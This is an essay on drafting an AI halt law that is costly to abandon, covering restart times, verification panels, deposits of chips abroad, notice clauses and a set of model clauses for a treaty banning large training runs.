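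The new Department of Artificial Intelligence might defend the superintelligence ban, because its staff would have jobs and expertise to protect. But its routine work would be approving advanced AI that the law allowed, and it would have even more to do if Congress lifted the permanent ban and kept the approval system. The department's survival would therefore be poor evidence that the ban was secure.

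Voters' fear of superintelligence is the main remaining deterrent to repeal, and nobody has measured how severely voters would punish one. The law's lack of a release condition could weaken that punishment. If B were caught building superintelligence, Congress could respond in kind only by changing or repealing the law. A government that simply wanted to race could propose the same repeal and accuse B of cheating, and the law would contain no test of whether the accusation was true.

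## How an AI halt law could be drafted to be costly to abandon

A legislature that wants its Halt Act to last can raise the cost of revoking it or reduce the temptation to do so. Reducing the temptation looks more promising when the prize is as large as superintelligence, because most of what A would gain by racing depends on B not racing too.

### How a slow restart can replace a penalty

In the original halt game, A gets 5 by racing alone because it has a head start. Suppose instead that A repeals its law openly and then needs two years to rebuild its data centres. B learns of the repeal the same day and also needs two years. Both are ready to race at the same time, so A gets 1 from repeal, compared with 3 from keeping the law. A would therefore keep the law even without a penalty for repeal.

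A's head start is the time B takes to notice, plus the time B needs to restart, minus the time A needs to restart. If both need 24 months to restart and B notices A's secret rebuilding after two months, A's head start is two months. In a ten-year halt with a prize of 50, A gets about 1.8 from cheating, less than the 3 it gets from complying. If A can restart in six months while B needs 24, the head start is 20 months. A then gets about 9.2 from cheating, and only a penalty of at least 6.2 would deter it.

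Both countries should therefore need about the same time to restart. A long restart also helps, because satellites and inspectors have many chances to spot a two-year construction project. These figures assume, as before, that A gains nothing more from its head start once B is racing too. If a two-month lead were enough to win the whole prize, A would again be choosing between 50 and 3.

A notice clause, under which repeal takes effect only after a year, serves the same purpose as a slow restart but is weaker, because the legislature can delete it in the bill that repeals the ban. A's companies could then start racing the next morning. If A had taken its data centres apart, it would still have to rebuild them after repeal.

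Schelling (2009) made a similar point about nuclear disarmament in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, arguing that what matters is how many weapons a country with none could build, and how fast. The United States took about five years to build its first two, but India, which had already made some, might need only a few weeks. Disarmed countries could deter each other by threatening to match any rearmament promptly. But Schelling feared that they would also keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans", and that whoever rearmed first would coerce or attack the others. If A and B merely switched off their AI chips, they would create a similar danger.

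The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that major powers would disarm only once they had accepted that a few nuclear weapons are not much use for defeating armies, and had arranged a swift conventional response to violations. It said they would then be less tempted to rebuild and less alarmed if a rival did. Strong enforcement would help an AI halt too. But the point about military usefulness doesn't apply to AI, because a government can fear superintelligence and still believe that whoever controlled it would win.

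### Deciding when the halt ends

The simplest drafting device is to give the law no expiry date. Congress had to renew the American anti-satellite ban every year, and it lapsed after its supporters lost one close vote. A permanent law doesn't change A's payoffs, but its opponents have to get a repeal past every body that can block it. They could still cut the regulator's funding, so the act should provide a source of money that doesn't depend on a yearly vote, such as a fee on permitted AI services.

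A permanent law can still include regular reviews. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would last indefinitely, with a review conference every three years. A's legislature could hold similar reviews without setting a date for the halt to lapse by default.

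A precise condition makes it harder for a government to end the halt on a pretext. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and requiring approval for those above 10²². Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) would have to be in a declared facility. Officials could still argue about how to count operations, but they would have far less room to argue than European negotiators had over the word "comparable".

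The act should also name who decides whether B has broken its ban and set a deadline for the decision. President Madison decided alone in 1810, and he accepted a letter as proof. A panel that included opposition nominees and experts from neutral countries would be harder to satisfy. The draft treaty gives an accused state five days to explain itself, and 24 hours to admit inspectors once the treaty's council approves an inspection. But the council would at first consist only of the United States and China and would act by consensus, so either could block an inspection of itself. A panel under A's own law could make a finding without B's consent, though it could not force B to open a site.

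The act should name a panel to certify whether the conditions for ending the halt have been met. This protects audience costs, the political penalty leaders face for breaking a public commitment, because the panel could publicly reject a false excuse. A determined government could still pack the panel, or leave seats empty so that it couldn't meet. To guard against empty seats, the act should keep the halt in force if the panel misses its deadline.

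Giving the president no power to waive the law isn't enough, because the president can decline to enforce it, as the TikTok case showed. Letting outsiders sue the government could make this harder. British courts have enforced the Climate Change Act's procedures, but a Canadian court left enforcement of the Kyoto act to Parliament, and American federal courts require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury. Letting outsiders sue the developer directly may work better. A company that had lost business by obeying the halt could then ask a court to stop a competitor that violates it, even if the president had told prosecutors to do nothing.

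That right would make it harder for the government to quietly stop enforcing the ban, but the legislature could abolish it when it repealed the ban. The government might also withhold evidence on national security grounds or do the banned work in its own laboratories. ControlAI's British draft addresses the government's own work by binding the Crown as well as companies.

### Slowing repeal down

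The popular vote compact restricts withdrawal in the last six months of a presidential term, and the draft treaty requires 12 months' notice. A notice clause in an ordinary statute is weaker unless a constitution or an enforceable agreement protects it. It is still worth including, because if A proposed a bill to delete it, B would know immediately that A wanted to race without warning.

Supermajority and referendum clauses make repeal harder without changing what A would gain from it. They are reliable only where a constitution supports them, as in New South Wales. Elsewhere, an ordinary majority could probably repeal the clause along with the ban. A clause requiring express repeal would prevent only accidental repeal.

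### Giving people something to lose

Contracts that promise companies compensation if the halt ends, enforceable in the way *Winstar* suggests, would make the halt more costly to revoke. But a company that was promised more than it would lose from repeal would have a reason to lobby for repeal. If A promised $10 billion to a company that would lose only $2 billion, for example, the company would gain $8 billion from repeal. The payment should therefore be no larger than the company's loss, and a government that expected a prize of 50 could easily afford that.

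A deposit abroad is harder for A's legislature to cancel. In the most practical version, A keeps AI chips in another country and uses them remotely. Patell and Guest suggest that the deposit could grow with the economy, so it wouldn't become trivial as AI made the country richer. They also note that if the host could destroy the deposit at the first sign of a breach, the depositor would find it harder to steal back, because it would have to attack the host and its main target at the same time.

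The drafters must also decide what happens if nobody can agree whether A has broken its word. Patell and Guest point to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which allowed a participant to report a serious breach to the UN Security Council. Sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" procedure in August 2025, and the UN reimposed the sanctions a month later, over Russian and Chinese objections. A similar rule for the deposit would prevent A's allies from protecting A by blocking a vote. But it would also make a false accusation more dangerous, so the host should need a finding from inspectors before disabling anything.

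The law can also create beneficiaries who would defend it, such as safety institutes with their own income, or companies that have switched to narrow AI for medicine or driving. Australia's Clean Energy Finance Corporation survived the end of the carbon price but did not prevent it. The same could happen with a safety institute and the ban, unless the institute's funding depended on the ban.

Converted companies are useful allies only if they would earn less after repeal. The draft treaty would let companies keep their chips and continue to run existing AI models, which could keep many of them profitable during a halt. But they would also keep engineers and hardware that they could move back to AI development, so A could restart faster.

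### Making the restart slow

Scher and colleagues chose a permissive approach to hardware that would let chips keep running permitted AI under inspection. They calculate that 100,000 H100s can reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours, and that a training run a thousand times larger would take the same chips about four months. They acknowledge that their approach could leave little time to stop a country that openly broke the agreement, and they mention several stricter options.

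| What happens to the hardware | Time needed to restart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips run permitted AI under inspection | Hours | A can expel the inspectors and begin |
| Each country holds a kill switch for the other's chips | As long as it takes to replace disabled chips | A rival could use the switch without good reason |
| New chips need regular approval from several countries | As long as it takes to replace chips that lose approval | A country could make chips without the lock |
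| Chips are in a third country | As long as it takes to replace them | The host may give in to pressure |
| Existing chips and the supply chain for new ones are gone | Perhaps a decade or more | People lose most permitted AI too |

A middle course would be to dismantle the largest data centres and leave smaller ones running. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did something similar with warships, listing the ships each country had to scrap. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave, and the limits ended two years later. Japan began building the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937 and completed it in December 1941. The United States had begun a new battleship a week before *Yamato* and completed it eight months earlier. Slow construction gave Japan's rivals time to respond, although Japan hid how large *Yamato* was.

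AI hardware is easier to hide than a battleship. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s, but that finding groups of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. They also estimate that smugglers had taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025. If B had a large hidden stock of chips and A did not, B could restart sooner than A even if their official restart times were equal.

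Better algorithms can also shorten a restart. The draft treaty cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, a task that once needed 100,000 chips would need about 400. A halt law that dismantled data centres but allowed research on algorithms to continue would slowly lose its main protection, which is why the draft treaty restricts research too. Research restrictions are harder to verify, and they end as soon as the legislature repeals them, whereas a demolished data centre would still have to be rebuilt.

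Dismantling also weakens A's threat to resume if rebuilding is expensive. The drafters should therefore look for steps that are slow but inexpensive to reverse, such as storing parts of each data centre in different places and removing its power connection.

### Turning matching laws into a treaty

Once B and C have passed equivalent laws, the Halt Act could require A's government to offer them a treaty on the same terms. Under that treaty, repeal would also break a clear international obligation, and B would have the inspection rights that a statute can't give it. Scher and colleagues describe a path in which the United States and China first exchange information about data centres and large training runs, and agree to binding limits only later. Conditional laws would fit partway along that path.

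A country leaving the proposed treaty would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment during the 12-month notice period. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other countries could use sanctions and, as a last resort, military force against it.

The country most likely to leave is one that wants to race, and it would have little reason to disable its chips before leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and that sanctions did not stop its weapons program. Attacking American or Chinese data centres could start a nuclear war, so each country might doubt that the other would attack. It would be safer to adopt measures that slow a restart at the beginning of the halt, when every country still wants it to work.

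A treaty could even make it easier for an American president to end the halt. The Constitution doesn't specify who may withdraw from a treaty, and presidents have withdrawn without a vote in Congress. The Halt Act should therefore stay in force alongside the treaty and state that leaving the treaty doesn't end the ban.

### A model set of clauses

The clauses below combine the devices that seem most useful. The training limit comes from the draft treaty, and the other numbers are illustrative.

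1. **Ban.** No person, company or public body in A may use more than 10²⁴ operations to train an AI system. The ban starts on passage. It lapses after one year if B and C have not adopted equivalent bans, and otherwise has no expiry date.
2. **Restart time.** A dismantles its largest data centres in stages, on the same dates as B and C, until each country would need at least 18 months to resume.
3. **Panel.** Nine experts, three of them from neutral countries, decide whether other countries are complying. They must answer any complaint within 21 days. Six votes are needed to find a breach, and without that finding the ban continues.
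4. **Release.** If the panel finds that another country is exceeding the limit, and that country does not stop within 14 days, A may resume work up to the scale the panel found. The ban returns when the breach ends.
5. **Enforcement.** No official may waive the ban. Anyone harmed by a breach may sue the developer.
6. **Deposit.** A keeps some of its permitted chips in a neutral country. The host disables them if the panel finds that A has exceeded the limit, or has begun to rebuild, without a release under clause 4.
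7. **Notice.** A repeal, or an amendment that raises the limit, takes effect after 12 months.
8. **Joint change.** A, B and C can loosen or end their bans together without losing their deposits.
9. **Treaty.** Once B and C have matched the ban, A must offer them a treaty on these terms. Leaving the treaty does not end the ban.

The second clause uses fixed dates to avoid a deadlock. If each country dismantled a data centre only after the others had done so, none would begin. The panel's powers over the deposit would also have to be in the contract with the host, because A's legislature could abolish a panel that existed only in A's law.

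### A new majority

Suppose a party that opposed the halt wins an election in A and repeals the whole act in one bill, including the notice clause. The repeal also ends the right to sue for future breaches. But the data centres are still dismantled, and the host still has A's deposit, worth 2 in this example.

B can see the repeal bill pass and start rebuilding the same day. If it does, A has no head start and gets 1 from racing, minus the deposit, which leaves it with -1 instead of the 3 it would get from keeping the law. Even with a prize of 50 and a ten-year halt, B could wait more than nine months to start rebuilding before repeal became worthwhile for A. Without the deposit, B would have less than five months. An 18-month restart might also last until another election, which would give A's voters a chance to change their minds.

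A less confrontational majority might keep the act but raise the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The host's contract should therefore refer to the original limit and to what A physically does, so that A can't change the contract's terms by amending its own statute.

### A false accusation of cheating

Suppose A's president wants to race and announces that secret intelligence shows a banned project in B. The panel has 21 days to examine the evidence and ask B for access. If it finds no breach, the ban continues, and the president has to ask the legislature to repeal it openly after experts have rejected the main reason for doing so.

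An alarm raised in good faith can also be wrong. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that B is cheating, and that A's intelligence services would detect 90 percent of real projects but also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of cases where no project exists. After one alarm, the chance that B is cheating is about 32 percent. If an independent inspection with the same error rates also found signs of a project, the chance would rise to 81 percent. The panel should therefore look for a second source before it releases A.

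B might refuse an inspection because the suspected site has military secrets. The panel could treat the refusal as evidence, but if refusal alone ended the ban, A could free itself by asking to inspect sites that B would never open. The draft treaty limits inspections to 20 a year in each country and requires both the accused and the accuser to approve the inspectors. These rules would prevent some abuse, though a country with something to hide could delay inspections by disputing the choice of inspectors.

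### A real breakthrough abroad

If B really is rebuilding and A notices after two months, the panel's work and the 14-day deadline could add another five weeks, giving B a head start of a little over three months. In a ten-year halt with a prize of 50, B would get about 2.3 from cheating and 3 from complying, so the clauses could deter B as well as release A. They would work less well if B hid the project for a year.

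A new algorithm would be a much harder test. According to an estimate in the draft treaty, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of about seven. A larger breakthrough might let a country outside the halt build superintelligence with unmonitored chips. A's 18-month restart would then be useless, and the release clause would let A resume only after it was too late to catch up.

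The best immediate response might be to tighten the halt. The draft treaty would let the head of its technical body lower the training limits at once for 30 days, after which the council would have to approve the change. The model clauses would need a similar emergency power and plans for joint pressure on the country with the new algorithm. If that failed, A and B might do better to resume together under inspection than to start a secret race. Schelling suggested a similar "rearmament agreement" for countries that had given up nuclear weapons, though he was not confident it would work.

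### The case against binding tightly

A law that is hard to abandon may preserve a mistake. Nobody knows exactly how much training makes an AI system dangerous, so the law could set a limit too low and block useful medical research for years, or set it too high and give false confidence. A halt can also last after it is no longer needed. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting restrictions once alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, has solved problems for years and experts agree on the methods. A's law also needs a condition for ending the halt, or it will punish a government for resuming when it is safe to do so.

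The model clauses are also open to a democratic objection, because they would let today's majority give a panel with foreign members, and a foreign host, power over a decision that later voters may see differently. Schelling asked whether a political party could campaign to leave a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons, and how other nations would respond. If B needed two years to restart and A only a month, B might have to start rebuilding when A's opposition rose in the polls, so the campaign alone could end the halt. With equal restart times, B could wait for the repeal to pass before rebuilding, and A's voters would be freer to debate it.

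Binding A too tightly can also make it hard to believe that A would resume if B cheated. If resuming would still mean losing its deposit and reputation and spending years rebuilding, B might expect A to do nothing. A Brookings (2012) paper on nuclear abolition argued that a treaty would need clear rules for how major powers might rearm after a violation. The equivalent for AI is a release clause that states what A may resume, and returns its deposit, once the panel finds a breach.

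Supporters of a binding halt can answer much of this by making the law rigid only while others comply. A would lose its deposit only if it broke the halt first. If B broke it first, A could respond without a penalty, and a joint decision to end the halt would release everyone. A's legislature could still repeal the law alone if it accepted a loss that voters knew about in advance.

This reply is weaker when the rules are mistaken but everyone is obeying them. A might want to loosen a limit that was doing more harm than good, but B might refuse because A would benefit more from the change. The panel could be given power to adjust the limit within a narrow range, but a wide range would let governments influence the limit through their choice of panel members. Countries that want a halt to be hard to abandon may therefore have to accept that mistakes in its rules will sometimes be hard to fix.
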